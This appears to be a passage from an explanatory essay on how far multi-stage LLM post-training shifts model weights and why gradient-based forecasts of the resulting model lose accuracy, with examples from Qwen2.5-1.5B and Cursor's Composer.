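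Taking more steps can move the weights further. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 30,000 steps in the same direction would move a weight by about 0.03, which is more than the median weight size in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Real steps partly cancel, so most weights would move less. But long runs have already changed more than 60% of a model's stored weights, and straight-line forecasts become unreliable when researchers extend them too far. Developers rarely publish how far post-training moves their models' weights, so nobody outside the largest companies can say whether that distance is still small.

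### A new base model at every stage

Modern post-training also has many stages. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes repeated rounds in which a model generates new answers, a judge or reward model scores them, and developers train on the results. It also compares the resources that complete post-training at the frontier now requires with those that pretraining required in early 2023.

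Dividing post-training into stages helps researchers explain it, because they can measure new gradients at the start of each stage. In the earlier two-weight model, a single linear prediction was 2, while the true change was 3. If the same change is divided into ten equal stages and the gradients are measured again at the start of each, the ten predictions add up to 2.9. In general, using ten stages that all go in the same direction cuts this kind of error by about a factor of ten.

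Like the step-by-step use of the kernel, this doesn't help with a forecast made before training begins. Much of the data for later stages also doesn't exist at that point, because the model will generate it, whereas developers can collect pretraining text in advance.

Cursor has trained Composer on its interactions with real users, releasing an improved version several times a day. Each update is probably small, and engineers could measure the current model's gradients before making the next one. But the rewards depend on what users ask for and how they respond, so forecasting next week's model would also require predicting how people will use every version released before then.
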